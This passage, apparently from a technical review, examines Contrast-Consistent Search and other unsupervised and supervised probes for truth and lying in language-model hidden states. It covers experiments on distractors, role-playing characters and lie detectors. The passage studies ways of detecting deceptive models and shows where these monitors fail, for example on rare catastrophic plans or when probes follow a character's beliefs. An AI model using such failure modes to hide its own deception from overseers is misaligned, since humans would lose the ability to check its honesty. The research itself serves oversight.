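| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
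| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each term blocks a trivial solution that the other allows. A probe trained with only the consistency term could give every text a probability of 0.5, and one trained with only the confidence term could classify every text as false.

Burns and colleagues train the probe from a random starting direction for 1,000 passes over the data, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They repeat this ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss, so choosing between runs doesn't require labels either.

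### The unresolved sign

The last two rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers. Replacing $\theta$ and $b$ with $-\theta$ and $-b$ changes every probability $p$ to $1-p$, which turns a probe for truth into a probe for falsehood. The loss can't be used to tell which is which. For the pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the flip gives 0.1 and 0.8, so the "Yes" score falls from 0.85 to 0.15. The loss changes from 0.05 to 0.02, but only because the original probabilities add up to slightly more than one, and that doesn't indicate which text is true.

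CCS divides the answers into two groups without establishing which group is right. Burns and colleagues try both labelings on the test set and report the higher accuracy, so a probe that gets 30% right under one labeling is reported as 70% accurate. No result can fall below 50%, and a probe that guessed at random on 400 test questions would score about 52% on average. The other methods in their main comparison don't get this advantage.

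A few labelled questions would usually be enough to identify which side of a CCS probe corresponds to true answers. If the probe separates true from false answers with 71% accuracy, one labelled question identifies the right side 71% of the time, and a majority of 11 does so about 93% of the time. But CCS is meant for questions that nobody can label, and the side identified on easy questions might be the wrong one for them.

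Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels, though they didn't test it. Suppose CCS puts "Seattle is the capital of Washington" and "Olympia is the capital of Washington" in different groups. If the grouping is right, exactly one of the statements is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group where CCS puts this combined statement is the false group.

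Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, use conjunctions in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised. This requires a probe that works on both simple and compound sentences, but *CCS on Compound Sentences* finds, across about 500 evaluations, that probes trained on simple sentences are unlikely to work on compound ones in Llama 2 70B. The probes did somewhat better in Llama 3 70B.

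### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder, which reads a whole text at once. GPT-J predicts the next token, as today's chat models do. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have both an encoder and a decoder. The datasets cover sentiment, news and encyclopedia topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. Each has about nine wordings of the question and 1,000 examples, except for one dataset with 500 examples. The researchers trained CCS on 60% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

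The main baseline is zero-shot prompting, in which the model answers without any solved examples. Its calibrated version shifts the decision threshold until the model gives each answer half the time, which suits balanced data. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same hidden states, estimates the highest accuracy to expect. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and wordings. The row for the top principal component shows a simpler unsupervised method.

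| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 87.9 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

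The mean gain of 4 points, from 67.2% to 71.2%, comes from five of the six models. It leaves out T0 because that model's training data included nine of the ten datasets and some of the test questions. CCS closes about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot prompting and the labelled probe.

Almost two thirds of the total gain comes from T5, whose own answers were not much better than guessing. Without T5, the average gain is under 2 points. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of an average accuracy at no more than about 0.8 points, based on 3,800 test questions. That figure accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of models. The gain varies from −2.2 points for RoBERTa to 12.7 for T5, and this variation between models gives the five-model average a standard error of about 2.5 points. CCS fairly clearly beats prompting on some of these models, but it is much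 less clear that it would on a new one.

GPT-J's score is particularly relevant because it is the only model in the group with the design of current chat models. CCS reached 61.7% on it, while the labelled probe reached 78.1%, so the hidden states contained much more information than CCS found. Bashkansky and colleagues also describe CCS's performance on such models as poor, and investigate why.

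CCS depends less on the wording of the question than calibrated zero-shot prompting does. Its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting. This is probably limited evidence, because each CCS probe was trained on all wordings of a dataset together, while zero-shot prompting handled each wording separately.

### Transfer between tasks

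A probe might learn something specific to one dataset, such as which label tends to be right. To check, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. On most datasets, accuracy was close to that of a probe trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8%, 0.6 points above the average without transfer. Burns and colleagues suspect that easy tasks such as this one make the difference between right and wrong answers especially clear.

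These results suggest that the models represent something related to right answers in a similar way across tasks. But the hidden states of each test dataset were centred separately, so a probe needs a batch of examples from the new task. If the better labeling was also chosen separately for each test set, a direction that marked right answers on reviews and wrong ones on news would still count as transferring well. A stricter test would fix the direction's sign on the training dataset and keep it for the test sets.

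### How much the loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also classify the pairs by their top principal component, which requires no consistency loss or probe training. They take the difference between the centred hidden states in each pair, $\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-$, and find the direction along which these differences vary most. Pairs whose differences project to one side of zero along this direction form one group, and the rest form the other. The two groups can be labeled in two ways, and the choice is made as before. This method averages 70.1% accuracy, 1.1 points below CCS, but beats CCS on RoBERTa.

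The two methods are more alike than they look. Let $a_i$ and $c_i$ be the positions of a pair's two centred hidden states along some direction. Both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-c)^2] = \mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[c^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[ac].$$

The first two terms are large when the hidden states lie far from zero, as a confident probe requires. The last term adds to the variance when the two states lie on opposite sides of zero, as negation consistency requires. The squared difference is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 for positions of 2 and −2, zero for 2 and 2, and only 0.04 for 0.1 and −0.1. Maximising the variance therefore already favours confident, opposite values.

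Burns and colleagues also tried a third method, because variance depends on scale. Stretching one direction in the hidden state raises its variance, but the model's behaviour need not change if later layers shrink that direction. The third method looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. It compares the variance within the groups with the total variance, so scale cancels out. Its average accuracy is 70.2%. The three methods score within about a point of one another, so the contrast pairs and the centring probably matter more than the exact loss.

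Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what each loss term contributes. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B with both terms and with each alone. Their confidence term also rewards probabilities near 1, whereas the original rewards only those near 0. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 30 random starting points on five datasets where CCS works well.

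| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish-English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency term contributes less than the confidence term, which was meant to block a trivial solution. To check whether blocking that solution was enough, Schouten and Bloem dropped the confidence term but fixed the length of $\theta$ and removed directions in which the training data did not vary. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 74%, so the confidence term must do something besides block that solution.

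They attribute this to the confidence term pulling the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. When $\theta$ has a fixed length, only these directions can give probabilities near 0 or 1. On IMDB, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the data, while those trained with the consistency term alone had almost no overlap with the leading components.

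Without this pull, a probe can look consistent because the data hardly vary along its direction. If the sigmoid receives 0.01 for one text and 0.02 for the other, the probabilities are about 0.503 and 0.505. The probe then rates both texts as slightly more likely true than false, which is a contradiction, but the consistency loss is only about 0.00006. A far more informative pair of probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2, has a consistency loss of 0.01. Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should be consistent relative to how much the data vary along its direction, and propose a method that measures this directly.

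They also found that the top principal component did much worse than CCS when probes read the hidden state at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself. The component scored 56% on comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the median CCS probe scored 92%, 98% and 93%. The useful direction was still among the leading components, second for cities and Amazon reviews and fourth for comparisons. CCS's loss can therefore help when something other than the right answer dominates the differences between pairs.

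But CCS is less predictable, because its result can depend on the random starting point. When CCS was applied at the answer token, the accuracy of single runs ranged from 49% to 90% on SNLI, another test of inference between sentences, and from 46% to 61% on RTE. Burns and colleagues keep the run with the lowest loss, but this avoids the bad runs only if runs with low loss also have high accuracy.

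### Hidden states and outputs

Burns and colleagues tested in three ways whether CCS only recovers the answer the model was about to give. If it did, it would be of little use when that answer is false.

In the original CCS experiments, hidden states from the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA gave higher accuracy than those from the end. If CCS only read off the coming answer, the last layer should have worked best, because it is closest to the output. But Halawi and colleagues got a similar result in GPT-J by reading answers directly with the logit lens, so a fair test of CCS should compare it with that method. Bashkansky and colleagues added such early-exit baselines to the original experiments to find out where CCS adds value.

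The second test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. Given text with nothing masked, its outputs should mostly repeat the input. Burns and colleagues also put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt and read the hidden state at the end, where the output has little to do with that word. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for predictions from the model's output. This is good evidence that CCS can use information that isn't available from the output, although it covers only one model and one sentiment task.

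In the third test, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8% with a probe on the encoder's hidden states, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with one on the decoder's, almost as large a drop as in zero-shot accuracy.

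Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier hidden states are more robust and less tied to the output. But the two probes also differ in how the model receives the text. For the encoder probe, the encoder receives the question and the proposed answer, and the decoder receives an empty text. For the decoder probe, the encoder receives only the question, and the decoder receives the answer. The encoder probe may be more robust because of this difference in input, not because its layers come earlier. Probing several encoder layers and several decoder layers, with each input format unchanged, would help separate the two explanations.

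The prefix also may not have misled the model at all. Burns and colleagues found that correct answers in the prefix had similar effects, so the model may have done worse only because the prompt was unusual. With the absurd answers, its most probable next tokens on IMDB shifted from "positive" and "negative" to irrelevant ones, including many numbers like those in the prefix. Burns and colleagues see this as some evidence of imitation, but producing numbers is a formatting error, which is different from internally representing a review as positive and labeling it negative.

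The effect also appeared in only one model. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* points out that the prefix barely changed zero-shot accuracy in the other five, so they don't really test robustness. On DeBERTa, CCS lost more accuracy than prompting did, falling from 78.5% to 75.4%, while calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 76.3% to 75.5%.

### What the experiments left out

*My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects that the accuracy figures measure how well CCS classifies reviews or news, not whether it recovers what the model knows. A useful first step would be to look at questions where the model's output and the CCS answer disagree. The critique also suggests a stronger baseline, a prompt that describes the model as an advanced AI that answers factual questions correctly. It notes that 71% accuracy means a 29% error rate, which is far too high for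 decisions about safety.

The balanced datasets also leave out questions whose answer is usually the same. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* gives the example of asking whether each plan an AI system proposes would be catastrophic. The right answer should almost always be "no", so subtracting the means would remove much of the signal that the probe needs. CCS would therefore be least dependable for rare dangers, which a monitor most needs to catch.

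Burns and colleagues did not test whether CCS can detect deception. They imagine agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying to other players. Such an agent might internally represent that a promise is false while making it, and CCS might be able to detect the mismatch. They knew of no suitable way to test this at the time. They also say that the method may need changes to ensure that it recovers whether a text is true rather than what the model says about it.

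## Why negation consistency does not single out truth

A probe would catch a lying Diplomacy agent only if it responded to truth and not to another feature that also takes opposite values for the two versions of a question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-no property of a question yields such a feature, although Burns and colleagues assume that few exist.

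### Any yes-no property fits the loss

Let $h$ be a rule that assigns 1 or 0 to every question $q$. Build a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability $h(q)$ and the "No" version the probability $1-h(q)$. The two terms of the CCS loss are then

$$L_{\mathrm{consistency}} = \big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\mathrm{confidence}} = \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0.$$

The first term is zero because the bracket reduces to $h-h$. The second term is zero because $h$ is 0 or 1, so either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. The probe's averaged answer is $\tfrac12\big(h + 1-(1-h)\big) = h$, so it answers "Yes" exactly when the rule gives 1. The proof works whether or not the rule tracks truth.

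Suppose the rule gives 1 when a question has an even number of words. The probe then outputs "Yes" for "Is Seattle the capital of Washington?", which has six words, and "No" for "Is Seattle the capital of Washington State?", which has seven. These answers contradict each other, but the loss is zero on both questions because it only compares the two versions of a single question.

The second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any list of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. It keeps the original probabilities where the answer already matches the list and changes each probability $p$ to $1-p$ where it doesn't, which reverses the answer. To make the losses exactly equal, Farquhar and colleagues replace the original confidence penalty with a symmetric one, the square of the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$.

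The sign of a CCS probe is unresolved because flipping every answer at once leaves the loss unchanged. This is a special case of the theorem, which allows each answer to flip separately. For 400 questions, all $2^{400}$ possible lists of answers can therefore have the same loss.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can produce these answers, or that training would find such a probe. CCS needs a direction in the hidden state along which the pattern appears. A direction for word count alone wouldn't work, because both versions of a question contain the same number of words and would get the same value. The word-count probe needs a direction along which the value is high when the count is even and the text ends in "Yes", or when the count is odd and the text ends in "No". A language model may well have no such direction.

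Truth has the same structure, though. A text in a contrast pair is true when the right answer is "Yes" and the text ends in "Yes", or when both are "No". If a model combines some other property with the final word in this way, subtracting the means won't remove the combination. Suppose the property is having an even word count, and half the questions have it. The combination is then high for half the "Yes" versions and half the "No" versions. The two averages are equal, so the subtraction leaves the pattern intact, just as it does with truth.

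Requiring the probe to be linear also restricts it only weakly when the training set is small. If the hidden state has more dimensions than the set has texts, a linear probe can usually split the texts in almost any way. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so this applies to sets of up to about 2,000 contrast pairs, with two texts in each pair. A probe that fits an arbitrary split would fail on new questions, but its training loss could still be close to zero.

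Farquhar and colleagues expect training to find whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. That feature could be truth, but the loss gives no reason to expect it, so we need experiments to determine which feature training finds.

### Random words and stated opinions

They tested Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and FLAN-T5-XXL. Besides CCS, they tried the top principal component and k-means, which sorts the differences between the two versions of each question into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, not just the one with the lowest loss.

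In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues took IMDB film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of both versions of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. In the second, a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review before the answer. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, but her opinions were random, so a probe that follows her perfectly is right about the review only half the time. In the third, which used the topics of encyclopedia texts from DBpedia, the model had to infer Alice's opinion.

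| Distractor | Chinchilla: accuracy on the truth | Chinchilla: match with the distractor | T5-11B | FLAN-T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" | 50%, the same as guessing | High for principal component and k-means; 100% for many CCS runs | Similar, with lower accuracies | More resistant, but some CCS runs follow the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | Low | High for all three methods | Similar | Similar with five statements of her opinion, though CCS runs vary |
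| Alice's refusal to say "company" | High on other topics; CCS runs split on company texts | Almost half of CCS runs | About 60% on other topics, much higher on company texts | High on all topics |

With the unmodified prompts, all three methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. So the information needed to classify them was available, and the added words led the methods to track something else. The CCS runs with random words fell into two distinct groups, although they differed only in the probe's starting point. Keeping the run with the lowest loss would help only if that run tracked the review, which the theorems give no reason to expect.

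"Banana" and "Shed" are about as prominent as distractors can be, because the probe reads the hidden state at the last token, which is now part of the added word. The probe also no longer reads at the answer, which could lower accuracy by itself. A control with "Banana" after every review would measure that effect. But the effect would not account for the probes that sorted the two words with 100% accuracy, which show that CCS training can settle on a feature unrelated to truth.

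The result for Alice's stated opinion is more realistic and held across the tested layers of Chinchilla, but it is less clear what the probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could match Alice's opinion by detecting whether the final word repeats hers. If she says "positive", the "positive" version contains a repetition and the "negative" version doesn't. Her word is probably also the more likely continuation, since according to the prompt everyone copies her. A probe for either property would match her opinion on every review, whether or not the model represents her as believing anything.

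### An opinion the model has to infer

The DBpedia experiment comes closer to testing a simulated belief. The prompt contains three solved examples in which Alice chooses between two topics for a text. In the modified version, she answers wrongly when the text is about a company, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word "company". The model then reads a new text that Alice has not yet classified. Half of the test texts are about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only texts on other topics, because including companies could have reversed all the answers of a probe that matched Alice's answers on companies.

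On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for companies but did well on everything else. The other two methods stayed accurate on companies. T5-11B's probes seem to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company. FLAN-T5's answers stayed accurate throughout. The effect appeared with one method on one of the three models.

The probes that followed Alice may have classified the prompts correctly. Each version of the prompt ends with a sentence reporting that Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". Taken literally, the true report for a company text is that she picks the wrong topic. Even so, CCS gave two incompatible sets of answers from the same hidden states, and a user without labels couldn't tell which set they had.

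The fourth experiment had no planted distractor and used TruthfulQA with three prompts: a plain one, one that asks for literal and carefully researched answers, and one that attributes these instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave poor accuracy and the other two gave higher accuracy, especially for k-means and the principal component. T5-11B mostly performed at chance, and the differences were less systematic on FLAN-T5.

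Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such instructions. That seems too strong, because Burns and colleagues had said that CCS requires the model to judge the text while processing it, and an instruction to ignore myths may make it do so. Picking the best prompt still requires labels, however, which is a practical problem.

### What the contrast pairs do

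Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS with those of the top principal component. If two classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $c$ make independent errors, they agree on a share

$$ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

of the questions, or 82% when both are 90% accurate. The actual agreement was higher than this in every combination they tested. They conclude that the consistency condition does little. Emmons (2023) had already argued from the original results that the contrast pairs do most of the work.

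The conclusion about the pairs seems right, but the agreement between the classifiers is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because two classifiers also agree more than independent ones would if the same questions are hard for both. Farquhar and colleagues say that the principal component ignores consistency entirely, but maximising variance already favours opposite values within a pair.

If the pairs account for most of a probe's accuracy, an untrained probe might also do well. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested this by leaving probes at their random starting directions. It used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained on labels reached at least 90% accuracy. The random probes averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets, and choosing the better of the two signs explains only a small part of this result. If truth accounts for much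 of the difference between the two versions of a question, even a direction that is only slightly aligned with truth will sort many questions correctly.

CCS still did better than random probes. A CCS researcher fairly pointed out in a reply to the post that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five. Roger also found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each one. That probe evidently detects something the datasets share, and 75% on a dataset is a more informative baseline for its accuracy than 50%.

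### Many directions, perhaps one distinction

Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time keeping the new probe at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, the average accuracy had fallen only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger took this to mean that at least 20 directions are candidates for the model's beliefs. Combinations of them often work as well, so even choosing which of the 20 to include would take 20 yes-no decisions.

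The reply disputes that these are different candidates. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many planes can separate them. Suppose every true text has the hidden state (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). Each coordinate then classifies every text correctly, and although the three directions are at right angles, they always give the same answers. This explanation fits another of Roger's experiments, in which removing the single direction between the average hidden states of true and false texts reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%.

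So the 20 directions may all mark the same distinction. Identifying beliefs depends on whether low-loss probes disagree about the answers. The Alice experiments show such disagreement, but the search for perpendicular directions does not. Running that search on the company texts and counting how often the probes contradict each other would combine the two tests.

A stronger objection from Roger is that, on test questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than the $0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.2$ that comes from giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probes often rated both versions of a question as true, or both as false, but gave the right one a higher probability, so the averaged answer was still correct. The reply says that accuracy matters more than loss, and that a user can always include the questions of interest in the training data, since CCS needs no labels. This defends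 CCS as a way of sorting answers into two groups, but not the idea that the groups are right because the probe is consistent.

GPT-J's probes also depended on what followed the answer. When Roger added "That's right!" or a request for a mark, CCS at the last layer became much less accurate, while a probe trained on labels did not. Probing eight layers earlier reduced the loss of accuracy. This sensitivity to endings makes the missing "Banana" control more important, though UnifiedQA's probes were unaffected by them.

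### Statements with "not" in them

A probe can be negation-consistent on contrast pairs and still mishandle a sentence such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes on negated sentences in LLaMA-30B. They trained the probes, which were small neural networks, on labelled true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, leaving out one subject for testing. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions of those facts, they were right only 37% to 41% of the time.

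A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right before. The actual scores lie between that and guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

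The failure of these probes shows that labels on ordinary statements don't solve the identification problem either. It isn't direct evidence about the CCS loss, because the probes weren't trained with CCS. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth.

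### Could more constraints identify the truth?

The defence of CCS is that its loss was never supposed to identify truth on its own. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) relies on the special structure of deep learning as well as on the absence of labels. Burns hopes that a model represents only a few features that behave like truth, and that actual truth is one of them. If so, a little extra information would pick it out. On this view, an arbitrary rule such as word count is no threat, because a model has little reason to represent it prominently.

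That is a reasonable answer to the theorems, which count rules that models might never represent. Further constraints could remove many of the remaining distractors. If a probe had to give the same answer to questions that mean the same thing, the word-count probe would fail on the two Seattle questions. The "Banana" probe would fail as well, since adding "Banana" doesn't change whether a review is positive.

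Simulated people are a much harder case. Farquhar and colleagues argue that language models benefit from representing what various people believe, including political groups, cultures, famous individuals and believers in particular superstitions, because this helps to predict what they write. Such beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Let $A(s)$ be 1 if a person believes statement $s$ and 0 if they reject it. For someone who is coherent and has a view on everything,

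$$A(\text{not } s) = 1 - A(s), \qquad A(s \text{ and } t) = A(s)\,A(t).$$

A coherent flat-earther satisfies both equations. They accept that the earth is flat, reject that it isn't, and reject any statement of the form "the earth is round and X". Adding more rules of logic doesn't help, because a false picture of the world can satisfy all of them.

People contradict themselves, so a strict test of coherence might exclude some of the people a model simulates. But the model's own beliefs, if it has any, may be no more coherent than its representation of a careful astronomer who thinks the sun orbits the earth. A strict enough test could reject the model's own beliefs and keep the astronomer's.

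Labelled questions would easily rule out the astronomer. In the ideal case, each label would halve the number of remaining candidates, so 20 labels would reduce about a million candidates to one. But labels can only separate candidates that give different answers to questions people can check. A simulated human expert would give the accepted answer to every such question, and so would a model that is more accurate than the expert. The two would differ only on questions without labels, which are the questions CCS was designed for.

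This argument works against a particular method only if the model stores its own beliefs and those of simulated people in ways the method can't distinguish. Nobody has shown that this is true in general. In a talk also called *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Varma suggested that the model's internal mechanisms might be used to find features that it represents in a structurally different way. The Alice experiments don't rule this out, because they tested only consistency and prominence.

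### Probes on models that play a role

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer a more direct test of whether probes follow the person a model is playing. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model also answered the same questions as an ordinary assistant. The final dataset has 8,916 responses, and none of the probes they tested uses CCS.

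In the first test, each answer kept the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could do well by recognising the role-play instructions and ignoring the answer. In the second, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the instructions for the character. In the third, the true answer broke the instructions and the false answer followed them. For example, the task might ask for $7+6$ in square brackets, with "(13)" and "[11]" as the two answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama, where a figure below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

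| What the probe learned from | Original instructions | Both answers in character | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
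| Statements, negations and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third and fourth probes do well until both answers appear under the same instructions. Their rankings then partly reverse, as one would expect if they had been detecting what the instructions called for. The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data include questions where following the instructions means giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the third test is not surprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because the training data contain no role-play of this kind.

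This result counts against the most pessimistic reading of the simulated-belief argument. At least in these models, a linear probe can separate what the assistant would say from what the character says, even while the model is in character. But finding that probe required labels and a deliberate effort to separate truth from obedience. A negation-consistent probe could just as well track what the character says.

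Avoiding the known distractors may not be enough to single out truth either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests that set truth against something else (obedience, the likelihood of the answer, and a character's private belief), but it scored only 0.171 when both answers appeared in character.

### Whether there is a belief to find

All of this assumes that the model has beliefs of its own. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the general arguments that language models can't have them. They reason that systems often need to track the truth to achieve other goals, and they treat whether a model has beliefs as a largely empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the philosophical commitments of the word "belief". They assume only that something in the model's weights leads to consistently successful predictions and that people would like access to it.

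von Klinski and colleagues use a practical definition. A model's default belief is what it consistently says as a helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and discarded the question if the assistant's answer was factually wrong. This makes the test possible, but it also means that default belief and truth always coincide in their data. A high score can't show which of the two a probe follows, and the difference matters most when a model is sincerely mistaken.

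Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to separate what a model believes from what it says, using 13 reasoning models with hidden beliefs that could be confirmed in their written reasoning. When 31 open models lied on instruction, four lie detectors all worked better on more capable models. On the 13 reasoning models, the two detectors that use hidden states and the one that uses output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a judge that reads the written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the models had been selected for beliefs that show up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

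## Repairs and harder tests of unsupervised truth probes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues drew a pessimistic conclusion from their experiments. In a poll, five of them gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS is unlikely to help directly in aligning AI systems, and about 70% that the same is true of other unsupervised methods based on consistency. Later researchers have tried to remove distracting features before training the probe, or to test consistency outside the hidden states.

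Schouten and Bloem's replacement for CCS solves a narrower problem by removing the dependence on a random starting point. It turns the search for a direction into an eigenproblem, which has an exact solution. Its accuracy is similar to that of CCS, but a distractor that takes clearly opposite values in the two versions of each question would satisfy its objective as well as truth does.

### Normalising within clusters

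*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tries to remove the influence of distractors. An added word such as "Banana" misleads the probe through its combinations with the answer word, and the usual subtraction of means does not remove these combinations.

Suppose that, along one direction, a text gets +3 if it combines "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −3 otherwise. Truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. Half of the "positive" versions contain "Banana" and half contain "Shed", so the threes cancel in the mean, and subtracting the mean doesn't remove them from the individual texts. A probe along this direction therefore sorts the reviews by the added word. Among the "Banana" reviews alone, however, every "positive" version has the +3, so their mean is 3 and subtracting it leaves only the contribution of truth.

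Cluster normalisation therefore works as follows:

1. Save the hidden states of both versions of every question at one layer, such as layer 24 of Mistral-7B.
2. Average the two hidden states in each pair.
3. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
4. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" versions from each "positive" version, do the same for the "negative" versions, and rescale both to unit variance.
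5. Train CCS, or find the top principal component, on the result.

Averaging keeps the clusters from forming around the right answers. One version of each question is true and the other false, so in the example their contributions of 1 and −1 cancel. This assumes the average contains no information about the right answer, which seems to hold in practice but hasn't been studied much.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B on film reviews. The test data always had the ordinary centring, because a probe should also work on texts outside the clusters.

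| Distractor | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The repair helps in three of the four cases but still leaves the unsupervised methods 8 to 17 points below a probe trained on labels. The experiments also suggest that the original distractor effects vary between models. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion. In the version where the model must infer her opinion, accuracy was high on three models even with ordinary centring, so the earlier Chinchilla result did not replicate.

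Cluster normalisation can remove truth along with the distractor when clusters are small, and some contain as few as five pairs. If the right answers in a cluster of five are random, there is a one in 16 chance that they are all the same, in which case subtracting the means removes both. The method also does not remove combinations of the distractor with truth.

Cluster normalisation doesn't reduce sensitivity to the prompt either. On CommonClaim, a set of statements that includes many common misconceptions, CCS with ordinary centring scored 66% with a plain prompt, 73% with an instruction to read claims literally, and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith. Cluster normalisation changed each figure by at most one percentage point. A labelled probe scored 81% with all three prompts, so the information was available under the plain prompt too, but the unsupervised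 probes recovered less of it.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

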